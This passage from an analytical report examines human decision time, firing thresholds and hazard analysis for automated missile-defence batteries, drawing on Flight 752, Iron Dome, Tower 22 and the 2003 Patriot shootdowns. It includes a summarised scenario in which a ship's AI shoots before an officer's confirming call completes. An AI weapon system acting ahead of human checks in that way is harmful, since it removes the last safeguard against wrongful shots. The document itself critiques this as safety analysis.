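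The American Physical Society also calculates what 30 seconds of decision time would cost. For the North Korean launch site it examined, the delay would leave nowhere safe to base ship- or drone-launched interceptors that could stop a Hwasong-18 in time. Interceptors in orbit avoid that problem, but the defence would need many more of them:

| Attack | Interceptors needed with no decision time | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds |
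|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s together | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s together | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Interceptors in orbit keep moving, so the defence needs enough of them to have one within reach of the launch site at all times. An interceptor that leaves 30 seconds later covers less distance, so the interceptors have to be closer together. The effect is worse for the Hwasong-18 because 30 seconds is a quarter of the interceptor's flying time, compared with about a seventh for the Hwasong-15.

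At the study's prices, the 1,500 extra interceptors needed against ten Hwasong-15s would cost roughly $30 billion to $50 billion. Those prices date from 2012, and cheaper launches could cut them by a factor of ten or more, according to the study. Its interceptor counts are optimistic in some ways, since they assume perfectly reliable interceptors and leave out Alaska and the northern cities.

Firing interceptors by mistake could be very serious, because they would fly over China and any that missed would come down in China or Russia. The American Physical Society therefore wants very high confidence that a detected missile launch is a real threat, but by its own timings nobody would have time to check. It says better sensors and machine learning might help, but that nobody has quantified the gain. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, also see no time for a human to decide on each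 shot from orbit in a large attack. Supporters and sceptics of the programme agree on the timing, though they disagree about whether to build it.

### A proposed five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The rule would stop a weapon from firing as soon as an operator, or another program, accepted the recommendation.

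The group takes its lower bound from studies of drivers who retake control of automated cars. It interprets them as showing that drivers with less than about three seconds cannot build even a minimal understanding of the road around them. Their understanding keeps improving up to about seven seconds, after which more time adds little. Five seconds lies in the middle of that range. The group bases its upper bound on research on identifying targets in combat, where position updates that arrived about ten seconds late made identification significantly worse.

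The driving evidence supports the claim that people need a few seconds to take in any new situation, but it is a weaker guide to how many seconds are enough for an air-defence operator. A driver looks up and sees the road itself, while the operator sees only symbols drawn by software and may have to make a phone call to check them. However, a trained operator who is already watching the screen could react faster than a distracted driver. Neither difference is a reason to choose five seconds over four or twenty.

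The case for the ten-second upper bound is even weaker. Late position data make the display inaccurate, but a delay in firing does not if the radar keeps updating. The group also cites Patriot and Aegis as fast systems that keep a person involved, with time to supervise "in the low single-digit seconds", which could be less than the group's own minimum.

The rule would hardly apply to missile defence. Americans for Responsible Innovation exempts vehicle protection systems, defences against rockets and mortars, and "other inbound intercepts", and would let commanders waive the minimum in other cases. Chierici, in *Intent at Hypersonic Velocity*, a 2025 paper on the ethics of AI in air and space warfare, likewise wants a person to confirm each target's identity except in "extreme point-defence scenarios". The exemptions are understandable, since a compulsory wait would use up five of the example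 battery's six seconds against the faster missile. But when the battery fires at a friendly jet, it does so because something has labelled the jet as an incoming missile, so the exemption would remove the wait when someone needed to question that label.

### Flight 752

In January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq used by American troops and expected the United States to strike back. Its air defences around Tehran were on the highest alert, but the airport stayed open. About four hours after the missile attack, the operator of a mobile missile launcher mistook Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 for a cruise missile and shot it down just after take-off, killing all 176 people on board.

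The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) reconstructs the flight's last minutes, largely from Iran's final report. The Canadian investigators called that report evasive but found nothing that contradicts the times it gives.

- At 06:13:56, the operator detected the airliner and judged it a threat.
- At 06:14:19, according to Iran, he reported the track to a coordination centre. The message never arrived.
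- At 06:14:39, he fired without having received an answer.
- At 06:15:09, he fired a second missile.

Iran's final report attributes the shootdown to a radar that the crew had misaligned by 105 degrees. According to Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, an initial Iranian report gave the figure as 107 degrees. The Canadian investigators think a misalignment was likely. It would have made an aircraft climbing away from the airport, which was south-east of the radar, appear to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

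A commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that the operator had "10 seconds to decide". According to Iran's timeline, he had 43 seconds between detection and firing, including 20 after he tried to report the track. Iranian procedure required him to get approval before firing, and the investigators think it very unlikely that anyone had authorised him to fire without it. They could not confirm that he sent the message. If the link failed, they think an overloaded network or command post is a plausible cause. They found no evidence of jamming.

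Time pressure explains only part of the accident. The launcher had probably been operating for about six hours, and nine other flights had left the airport that night. The Government of Canada concludes that the operator's superiors had many chances to notice the misalignment, and they could have dealt with it before flight 752 took off.

Time pressure helps to explain why the operator didn't wait for an answer. There was no real deadline, since the aircraft was an airliner climbing away from an airport, but he believed it was a cruise missile, which made every second of waiting seem dangerous. A wrong label can therefore create false urgency as well as a false target, even when a person decides whether to fire. A five-second minimum would not have helped, because he took far longer than that and the rule exempts shots at incoming missiles.

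Assessors should therefore include any compulsory call, and a realistic wait for the reply, in the time budget. A 43-second exchange would fit into the battery's 78-second window against the slower missile, but not into the 6-second window against the faster one. In the faster case, a rule that requires outside approval forces the operator either to hold fire or to break the rule.

### Ways to gain time

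The formula shows how a designer can give a person more time to decide. The table shows how changing one feature of the example battery at a time affects the decision window for a single shot.

| Change | At 250 m/s | At 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Radar detects at 40 km instead of 30 km | 118 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Software classifies in 10 seconds instead of 15 | 83 seconds | 11 seconds |
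| Interceptor flies twice as fast | 82 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Battery may intercept at 3 km instead of 5 km | 89 seconds | 11 seconds |

Earlier detection adds the most decision time. For low-flying missiles, this usually means putting a radar on a mast or an aircraft to extend its horizon. Keeping an aircraft up around the clock takes relief crews and fuel, and its data link adds another possible point of failure. Making the two radars' position readings match also takes work, but a second radar can reveal a misalignment like the one in Tehran.

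The cheaper changes increase other risks. Software that classifies a track in 10 seconds will probably make more mistakes, because it has fewer radar echoes to analyse. Intercepting at 3 km brings the explosion and the debris closer to the people the battery protects.

Commanders can also make some decisions in advance. Suppose the base closes one low-level approach to all friendly aircraft and lets the battery fire automatically at anything that enters it. If six of the eight missiles come that way, the operator has only two left to judge and 28 seconds for each. However, the base's own aircraft can no longer use that airspace, and a damaged jet that strays into it may be shot down before anyone has looked at it. Engineers must also assure the rule as part of the system, and someone must have the authority to switch it on.

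Gopalaswamy and Dant want rules of this kind for Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, which wrote its rules beforehand and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches, so it can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection with no person involved. The comparison is limited because a false engagement may kill someone, while a false warning sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. There are also no thousands of real launches on which to rehearse interceptors in orbit. Gopalaswamy and Dant themselves ask what happens once an enemy has learned what makes the system more automatic.

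Another approach is layered defence, in which several systems can engage the same threat. A second layer can reduce the number of missiles that reach the battery, though it does not lengthen the battery's window for any one of them. If an outer layer stops four of the eight, the operator has 14 seconds for each of the rest. Operators in the outer layer can also hold fire on a doubtful track with less risk, since an inner layer may still be able to stop it.

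The layers of a defence against intercontinental missiles allow very different amounts of time to decide. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026), a talk by the chair of the physicists' study, puts the boost phase at about 3 minutes, the coast through space at 20 to 30 minutes and the final descent at about 30 seconds. The long middle phase gives people time to think, but the extra minutes only help if the sensors can tell the warhead from the discarded rocket parts, and possibly decoys, travelling with it.

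Each layer needs its own sensors, interceptors and crews, and one layer can make interception harder for another. The American Physical Society warns that a hit during the boost phase could leave the warhead intact but tumbling among debris, which could confuse the next layer's sensors. Stein and colleagues argue that an orbiting layer would be expensive and that Russia or China could easily get around it.

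### Spotting a wrong time budget in exercises

A time budget is only a calculation until crews have tested it with their equipment. The clearest sign of a wrong budget in an exercise is a shot that the operator approves on time but that still arrives too late.

Suppose the battery's designers promise the operator 6 seconds to decide against the faster missile, but in heavy traffic the software takes 19 seconds to classify a track instead of 15. The operator then has only about 2 seconds. An operator who consents after 4 seconds has acted within the promised time, yet the interception happens about 4.2 km from the base, closer than the 5 km limit allows. In the debriefing, people can easily mistake this for slow human reactions, and the unit may order more training when the fault is in the software or the time budget.

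To tell the two apart, the exercise staff need to record the time of each step: first detection, classification, the prompt on the operator's screen, consent, launch and interception. They can then compare each time with the budget. A late prompt suggests a delay in the tracking software or the network. If the prompt and consent are on time but the interception is late, the launcher was probably delayed or the interceptor was slower than planned. As with the software's response time, the slowest runs matter more than the average.

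Some signs appear in what crews do:

- They stop making a required call because they have learned that the answer comes too late.
- They approve every track in about the same short time, however ambiguous it is.
- They never fire a second shot in a scenario that should allow one.
- They switch to automatic mode earlier than the plan expects.

Each of these signs can have another cause, such as poor training or too much trust in the software, so testers should run the same scenario again with more time. If crews start making the decision and checking doubtful tracks more carefully, the original window was probably too short. If nothing changes, the problem is more likely to be how people use the time.

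An exercise can also hide an error in the time budget. Crews who know that the attack starts at ten o'clock are already watching when the first track appears, and a scripted coordination centre that always answers within five seconds makes it look as if there is always time to call. At least some runs should start without warning, at peak traffic and with a link that fails partway through.

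## Weighing wrongful shots against missed missiles

Extra time lets an operator check a track, but some doubt often remains when the deadline arrives. The battery must then fire or hold fire on a track that is only probably hostile. The probability needed to justify firing depends on how bad a wrongful shot would be compared with a missed missile.

### What each error costs

A false engagement can kill a friendly crew or, as with flight 752, everyone aboard an airliner. It is expensive even when nobody dies. In March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East. The newest version of the F-15 costs about $100 million.

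That price comes from *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, an article on the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz. Citing the Wall Street Journal, it reported that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot down all three American F-15s, although CENTCOM had blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". Shortly before, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, and Kuwaiti forces were on high alert. Failing to stop the drone may have made the mistaken shootdown more likely.

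A false engagement also uses up an interceptor and, like a correct one, drops debris. In March 2026, fragments of a ballistic missile that Emirati defences had intercepted killed two people on the edge of Abu Dhabi, according to Kurdistan24's *Falling Debris Kills Two in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Debris from a correct shot replaces the danger of a warhead, but a false shot endangers people who were in no danger. It can also provoke escalation if either side takes it as a sign that an attack has begun.

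The harm from failing to intercept a missile depends on what it hits, which might be a barracks or an empty field. At an air base, a hit on the runway could also ground the aircraft that defend against the next attack. Iron Dome takes this into account by calculating where each rocket will land and leaving alone those heading for open ground, according to Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*.

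### The firing threshold

Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, C_F the cost of a false engagement and C_M the cost of a missed one. If the battery fires, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost (the average over many such decisions) is (1 − p) × C_F. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × C_M. Firing is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_F < p × C_M

which rearranges to

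p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Someone has to say how many times worse a wrongful shot is than a missed missile, or the reverse. Only that ratio matters, so nobody has to put a price on a life.

| Judgement about the costs | Fire when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| A miss is ten times worse | 1 ÷ 11 = 0.09 |
| The errors are equally bad | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
| A false engagement is ten times worse | 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91 |

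Expressing the threshold as a number of aircraft makes it easier to judge. A commander who sets it at 0.09 is willing to fire at ten friendly aircraft to stop one missile. Someone who readily agrees that a miss would be "ten times worse" may hesitate when the same judgement is put that way.

The formula assumes that interceptors always hit. If they stop only 80% of missiles, a shot is worth less, and the first threshold in the table rises from 0.09 to 0.11.

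### Why the costs change during a battle

The battery spends an interceptor whether or not the track is hostile. When interceptors are scarce, the cost of spending one, C_I, belongs in the formula as a separate term:

p > (C_F + C_I) / (C_F + C_M)

Suppose a false engagement carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 10. The battery has one interceptor left, and there is a 50% chance that another missile will follow. Firing now would leave nothing to stop that second missile, so C_I is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the threshold becomes 6 ÷ 11 = 0.55. With a full set of launchers, C_I would be close to zero and the threshold would fall to about 0.09.

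American forces ran into this problem in 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that the war with Iran left them with between 759 and 827 Patriot interceptors, about a third of the pre-war stock (Stars and Stripes, 2026). CSIS also estimated that the stock of THAAD interceptors, which engage ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278. The true THAAD figure may be lower. *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors* (Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky, 2026) cites unnamed sources for the figure in its title, which refers to THAAD, but also quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the military had "a deep arsenal". CSIS estimates that new orders take about three and a half years for the latest Patriot interceptor and almost four and a half for THAAD, according to CBS News' *Ousted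 general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*.

In the CSIS analysis *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park warns that low stocks may force defenders "to take more risks with interceptions". Commanders already seem to be choosing what to protect. For much of August, US forces did not use high-end interceptors when Iran attacked oil tankers, but they reportedly fired Patriots at rockets aimed at American bases in Jordan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (2026). The formula supports that choice if a hit on a base would do more harm than a hit on a tanker.

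Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that warships in the Red Sea used interceptors costing a hundred times more than the Houthi drones they destroyed. This difference matters over a campaign, because an attacker who can buy a hundred drones for the price of one interceptor can empty the launchers, which raises C_I. The drone's price is irrelevant to any single shot, because the interceptor protects whatever the drone would have hit.

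A later defensive layer also raises the threshold. If an inner layer would stop 80% of the missiles that the battery lets through, the average harm from a miss by the battery falls from 10 units to 2, and the threshold rises from 0.09 to 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33. If the inner layer then runs out of interceptors, the threshold should drop back to 0.09, even if the track has not changed. A battery that relies on other layers therefore needs current information about their interceptor stocks, and an assessor should check what happens when that information is out of date.

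### The Iron Dome launch of March 2018

On the night of 25 March 2018, during a Hamas live-fire exercise in Gaza, Iron Dome mistook machine-gun fire for rockets heading towards the Israeli community of Zikim and launched interceptors that cost about $50,000 each. The Israeli army confirmed that nobody had fired a rocket. *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* (Gross) reports about 20 launches, while *Israeli interceptors deployed against machine gun fire, not rockets* (Ahronheim and Arab News, 2018) reports about 10. The interceptors destroyed themselves when they found no target, according to *Iron Dome detected machine gun fire across the border, officials say* (The Jewish Chronicle, 2018).

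Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who led Israel's air defences, said there had been "neither a human nor technical error". The army had deliberately made the system more sensitive because Palestinians were planning demonstrations in Gaza. He said there had been "five seconds to decide" and that the battery commander had decided correctly. An Iron Dome battery had also fired at nothing in November 2015, after gunfire in Gaza. Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) linked that launch to upgrades that had made the system highly sensitive.

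If a false launch wastes only the interceptor, a very sensitive setting is easy to justify. Suppose a rocket landing in a town does harm equivalent to $5 million. One interceptor costs 1% of that, so the battery should fire whenever the chance that the rocket is real exceeds 1%.

The launch had other harmful effects. Thousands of people ran to shelters, and Gross notes that false alarms can make residents less likely to take later sirens seriously. The army also fired tank shells at two Hamas positions. Gross suggests that soldiers may have believed the exercise was aimed at Israel, so the interceptors were perhaps not the only cause, but the sirens and explosions probably made that mistake more likely.

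Haimovich told reporters that the air force "tries to find a balance" between sensitivity and false launches. This is more realistic than his statement that in routine times the army takes no risk with "the slightest potential to harm citizens". Taken literally, that statement implies a firing threshold of zero, at which a battery would fire at everything.

If his account is right, the system worked as configured, so an assurance case has to justify the chosen sensitivity as well as show that the software applies it correctly.

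### The attack on Tower 22

Tower 22 is a small American outpost in Jordan that housed about 350 troops. Early on 28 January 2024, its radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The night crew was watching a friendly drone come in to land, and nobody assessed the object as a threat or ordered people to take cover. Four minutes later, an attack drone hit the living quarters. It killed three soldiers (National Guard, 2024) and wounded more than 70 people, according to The Washington Post (2025), which obtained the Army's investigation.

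Nobody fired an interceptor because the base had none. The investigation found that it had only electronic equipment for disabling or diverting drones. Four months before the attack, the Army's regional headquarters had turned down a request for a system that could shoot drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. Early reports were misleading about why nobody fired. Officials told reporters that troops hadn't tried to shoot the drone down because a US drone was returning at the same time, and KSL's *Enemy drone that killed US troops in Jordan* added that the base had Coyote interceptors.

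Gopalaswamy and Dant treat Tower 22 as a failure to tell a hostile drone from a friendly one, but that is only part of the explanation. Even if the crew had identified the drone correctly, they would have had no interceptor to fire. The headquarters had already weighed the risk to the outpost against another use for the equipment.

Correct identification could still have saved lives, because there was time to warn people. The threshold formula works for a warning as well as for a shot, and a false order to take cover does little harm beyond lost sleep. If a missed warning is 1,000 times worse than a false one, the crew should sound the alarm when the probability of an attack reaches about 0.1%. The crew had received an intelligence report about possible attacks some 90 minutes earlier, so the probability that an unidentified object flying towards the base was an attack very likely exceeded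 that threshold. Crew members told investigators that they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought too distant to matter.

People will soon ignore a siren that sounds every night, so the threshold for a warning cannot be set too low, but it should still be far lower than the threshold for firing. Software that uses a single "hostile" label for both will either warn too late or fire too readily.

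### When almost every track is friendly

The firing rule requires the probability that a particular track is hostile. That probability depends on how common hostile tracks are (the base rate) and on how good the software is.

The example battery sees 4,000 friendly tracks for every hostile one. Suppose its software correctly labels 99% of hostile tracks and mislabels one friendly track in 1,000 as hostile. For every 4,000 friendly tracks and one hostile track, it produces an average of 4 false hostile labels and 0.99 correct ones. About 20% of its hostile labels are therefore correct (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 4)).

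If the two errors are equally bad, the battery should never fire on that label alone. If missing a missile is ten times worse than a wrongful shot, the battery should fire at any track with more than a 9% chance of being a missile. Tracks with the label have a 20% chance, so the battery should fire at all of them, shooting at about four friendly aircraft for each missile.

For 99% of hostile calls to be right, the software can make only about 0.01 false calls per missile. With 4,000 friendly tracks for each missile, that is 2.5 false calls per million friendly tracks, a rate 400 times lower. Showing that software achieves this rate is itself a hard testing problem. The table gives the highest false-call rate at which a hostile label would justify a shot, under different judgements of how bad a wrongful shot is compared with a missed missile.

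| Judgement about the costs | Threshold | Highest false-call rate |
|---|---|---|
| A miss is ten times worse | 0.09 | About 2,500 per million |
| The errors are equally bad | 0.5 | About 250 per million |
| A false engagement is ten times worse | 0.91 | About 25 per million |
| A false engagement is 99 times worse | 0.99 | 2.5 per million |

The battery's ratio resembles that of the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, put the ratio of sorties to missiles at 4,000 to 1, though the figures give about 4,600 to 1.

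The board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, even a false-call rate of 2.5 per million would produce five false hostile calls. A supplier who quotes an error rate must therefore say whether it is per flight, per track or per update of the label, because these rates can be very different.

The share of hostile calls that are correct also depends on the traffic. In a heavy attack with only 40 friendly tracks for each hostile one, 96% of the same software's hostile calls would be correct. This helps to explain why the board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed in heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq in 2003. A heavy attack does not always lower the ratio of friendly to hostile tracks, however, because it can also bring many friendly aircraft into the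 air, as happened over Kuwait.

Closing an approach to friendly aircraft gives the operator more time and lowers the ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles there. If the ratio falls to 10 to 1, the software will be right 99% of the time when it labels something hostile, with no change to the software itself. The Defense Science Board recommended a related measure, safe corridors for returning aircraft. The gain from closing an approach may be smaller in practice, because damaged friendly aircraft may still stray into it, and the software will probably mislabel them more often than ordinary traffic.

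### Why a single accuracy figure is not enough

In the example battery's traffic, the software labels 99.9% of tracks correctly, but four out of five tracks it labels hostile are not hostile. A program that labelled every track friendly would miss every missile, yet its accuracy would be higher, at 99.98%.

A supplier could also test the battery's software on equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft. In that test, 99.9% of the software's hostile calls would be right. The supplier could report that figure honestly, even though only 20% of the battery's hostile calls at the base would be right.

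An assessor should instead ask for the rates of missed missiles and false calls separately, with the number of test tracks behind each. The supplier should break them down by type of object and by conditions such as jamming, because a low average could hide frequent errors on airliners. Both rates must come from the sensitivity setting that the unit will use. Raising the sensitivity catches more missiles but produces more false calls, so a supplier who takes each rate from its most flattering setting reports a combination that no single setting achieves. A graph of both rates across all the settings would have shown the Israeli army the false-call rate it was accepting when it turned up the sensitivity in 2018. The assessor can then combine the rates with the traffic expected at the site.

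### Who may set the costs

If nobody states how bad a missed missile is compared with a wrongful shot, the engineer who chooses the default firing threshold decides it by accident. An assessor can calculate the ratio from the threshold, because a threshold of p implies that a miss is (1 − p) ÷ p times as bad as a wrongful shot. A default of 0.3, for example, implies that a miss is about 2.3 times as bad. The assessor can then ask the people responsible for the battery whether they agree.

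The severity categories in MIL-STD-882E are too coarse to supply the ratio, since they put the death of one pilot and the loss of a full airliner in the same category. The local commander knows the threat and the remaining stocks, but is mainly responsible for the base. Airline passengers and people who live where debris could fall have no say in that chain of command, and they may be citizens of another country.

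Gopalaswamy and Dant compare the question with control of nuclear weapons, which governments settled through doctrine and law. They also describe how, in December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 nights in a row. The base detected them but could not establish their intent, and no one had the authority to act, which in effect set the threshold for action at 1.

A sensible arrangement would have the government set limits, such as a minimum threshold wherever airliners fly, and let commanders adjust the threshold within those limits. Engineers would estimate how many false and missed engagements to expect at each setting.

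Some people will object that lives should not be traded in a formula at all. One version is that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop an enemy from killing one, so the two errors do not belong on the same scale. Another is that soldiers have accepted risks that passengers have not.

The usual reply is that any firing threshold trades wrongful shots against missed missiles, whether or not anyone writes the trade down. Waiting for certainty doesn't avoid the trade, because certainty never comes, and a battery that never fires sacrifices the people it was meant to protect. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a battery can operate without making the trade, but it doesn't show which ratio is right or refute the view that killing is different from letting die. Someone who holds that view might accept a very high C_F, or might reject any finite value.

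A more practical objection is that we can only guess how much worse one error is than the other. If a missed missile is "about ten times worse" than a wrongful shot, the true ratio might be anywhere from 3 to 30, which puts the threshold for firing between a 25% and a 3% chance that the track is hostile. If that chance is 60%, the battery should fire under any of those ratios. The uncertainty matters only for tracks between 3% and 25%, and the government can decide in advance what the battery should do with them.

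People who disagree about the formula can still agree on measures that make the choice less frequent. Closing Tehran's airport would have protected the passengers of flight 752 without anyone having to weigh their lives against a missed missile.

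## Finding the ways the system could do harm

A firing threshold gives no protection if the probability behind it is wrong, or if the battery fires for a reason unrelated to the threshold. Hazard analysis is the organised search for such cases. Engineers should start it while requirements are still cheap to change and repeat it whenever the design or the use changes. For the example battery, it would run roughly as follows:

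1. List the losses that matter, such as the death of a friendly aircrew or a missile hitting the base.
2. List the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to each loss.
3. Turn each hazard into a constraint, a rule that the system must always obey.
4. Work out how the system could break each constraint.
5. Redesign the system or add a barrier, and keep the evidence that the change works.

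*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, identifies three hazards in friendly fire from ground-based missiles: a friendly aircraft flies within range, nobody correctly identifies it, and the missile system engages it. Nobody can remove the first hazard, because a missile battery has to share airspace with its own side's aircraft. McCarthy's safety constraints therefore deal mostly with identification and firing, and one requires a way to end an engagement after launch.

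Methods differ mainly in how they carry out the fourth step.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards. The analyst writes "battery fires at a friendly aircraft" at the top, asks what must have happened just before, and continues down to events simple enough that their probabilities can be estimated, such as a broken transponder. The analyst joins events with an AND gate if all of them must occur to cause the event above, or with an OR gate if any one is enough. If the events under an AND gate are independent, their probabilities multiply.

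Suppose the example battery is in semi-automatic mode and a wrongful shot needs three things to go wrong:

- the software labels a friendly track hostile (1 track in 1,000)
- the aircraft gives no IFF reply (1 in 100)
- the operator approves the shot anyway (1 in 10).

Multiplying them gives one wrongful shot per million friendly tracks. With 4,000 friendly tracks for each missile, the battery would fire at one friendly aircraft for every 250 missiles.

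But the software may treat a missing IFF reply as a sign that the track is a missile. In the worst case, every track it mislabels is an aircraft with a silent transponder. An operator who sees both a hostile label and no reply has two reasons to fire, and might approve nine shots in ten. The software still mislabels 1 track in 1,000 and transponders still fail to answer 1 time in 100, but the two failures are no longer independent. The rate of wrongful shots is now 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 900 per million tracks, so the battery would fire at 3.6 friendly aircraft for every missile.

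An analyst can build this dependence into the fault tree, but only if they notice it. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who supervised McCarthy's thesis, argues that probability calculations for complex systems too often treat the starting events as independent. She also objects that fault trees and similar methods concentrate on failures, even though an accident can happen when every component works as designed. Fault trees are still a good way to find a single broken part that could defeat two barriers.

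### Four questions about the command to fire

Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a program, an operator or a headquarters, gives commands based on a model of the situation, and feedback keeps that model up to date. In her theory, accidents happen most often when the model no longer matches the real situation.

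The analyst draws a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback comes back, then asks four questions about each command. The table shows these questions applied to the "fire" command in the example battery.

| Question | Harmful case | How it could happen with nothing broken |
|---|---|---|
| Could it be given wrongly? | An interceptor flies at a friendly jet | The jet's approach to the runway fits the written rule for a missile |
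| Could it be missing when needed? | A missile reaches the base | Two operators each think the other has taken the track |
| Could it come too early or too late? | The battery fires just before new radar echoes would have corrected the label, or intercepts inside the 5 km limit | The crew has trained to fire fast, or is waiting for a call that the procedure requires |
| Could it stop too soon? | The crew cancels the second shot while the warhead is still falling | The missile has broken up, and the software counts that as a success |

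The Joint Services guide lists four ways a software function can fail, which are similar to the questions in STPA. But STPA also applies its questions to people and headquarters, and to commands that are technically correct but wrong for the situation.

For each harmful case, the analyst looks for reasons why a sensible controller would act that way. Feedback might be missing, late or false. A second controller might be acting on the same situation without telling the first. McCarthy adds that someone might give the right command and nobody carry it out, so the analyst should also ask the four questions about "hold fire" and "abort". An order from headquarters to hold fire on a friendly jet is useless if it takes longer to reach the battery than the operator takes to decide.

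STPA produces no probabilities, so it can leave a programme with hundreds of scenarios and no ranking of which to fix first. An assessor would reasonably want to use STPA to find the scenarios and fault trees to estimate the probability of those that depend on measurable failures.

In 2006 Steven Pereira, Grady Lee and Jeffrey Howard described an early test of STPA, a safety assessment that looked for ways the US ballistic missile defence system could launch an interceptor inadvertently. The system joined sensors, command centres and interceptors from separate programmes, so each part could meet its own requirements and still combine dangerously with the others. Leveson, who invented STPA and so isn't a neutral source, has since said that the analysts found so many routes to an inadvertent launch that deployment and testing were delayed by six months. In many of those routes, she said, every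 component was working as intended. A method that looked only for broken parts would have had trouble finding such routes.

### Hazards in automated battle management

Newer software adds its own hazards. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) studied AI that helps crews track threats and choose a response. They split an engagement into four stages and listed what could go wrong in each, without using STPA. They identified 30 safety concerns, some of which are shown in the table.

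| Stage | Examples of what could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Sense | The system misses a threat, loses its track, or takes a friendly object for a threat |
| Communicate and choose a response | The recommendation arrives late, ranks the threats badly or relies on an outdated plan; the operator distrusts it |
| Engage | The chosen interceptor is offline, or the system launches the wrong one |
| Assess the result | The system records a miss as a hit, or takes too long to allow a second shot |

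The team sorted the causes into four types: operational problems, faults in how engineers programmed or trained the AI, poor interaction between people and machines, and enemy action. Many of the concerns have more than one type of cause. For example, a friendly object could be mistaken for a threat because of bad training data, a confusing display or deliberate deception.

Cruz and colleagues then worked through three imagined attacks. In the first, a nuclear-armed missile is flying towards the United States, and the AI recommends a different response from the one in the crew's plan. In the second, after many swarms of harmless surveillance drones, a warship's AI dismisses a smaller swarm that turns out to be hostile. The team points out that an enemy could cause this mistake on purpose by sending harmless swarms first. In the third, two AI systems give conflicting priorities for defending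 an airfield. The one with the regional picture prioritises stopping the enemy's bombers, while the local one prioritises dealing with the cruise missiles already on their way.

In the third attack, the system could do harm even if every component works. Each AI may be choosing the best action for the goal its designers set, but nobody has decided which AI takes priority. An analyst using STPA would catch this when drawing the diagram, which would show two controllers above one launcher. The same problem could arise in many parts of Golden Dome.

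The study is weaker on wrongful shots. It lists an operator who does not follow the recommendation as a possible insider threat, and its first scenario treats distrust of the AI as the central problem. It says that a ship firing at harmless drones may not be a safety concern in itself, and focuses mainly on the risk of enemy retaliation. It opens with a short story in which a young officer telephones his captain to query a missile warning, and the ship's AI shoots the missile down while he is still on the phone. The warning in the story is correct, but if the track had been a friendly jet, the call would have been the last safeguard, and the AI would have fired before the call could prevent it.

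The proposed remedies are sensible but general. They include time limits for the AI's recommendations, regular updates to its training data and to the crew's plans, and a manual override. The scenarios came partly from the students' experience, since two worked for the Missile Defense Agency and one was a Marine officer. This makes the list of scenarios a useful prompt for other analysts, but it does not show how often each hazard occurs.

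### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the war, killing three people.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait late on 22 March. As it descended, a nearby Patriot battery's software classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile. The battery challenged it by IFF and got no reply. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

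McCarthy summarises the RAF's inquiry, which found problems well beyond the battery:

- **The classification rule.** It had to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so it was broad enough to include a jet coming in to land. The inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed it to the missiles that Iraq was known to have.
- **The Tornado's IFF.** There is no evidence that it answered any challenge during the flight. The inquiry concluded that a power fault was the likeliest reason, and that the cockpit might give no warning of such a fault. The navigator had checked the switches, and they were set correctly.
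- **The battery's isolation.** Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It had no data link to its battalion headquarters and could talk to it only by radio through another battery, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
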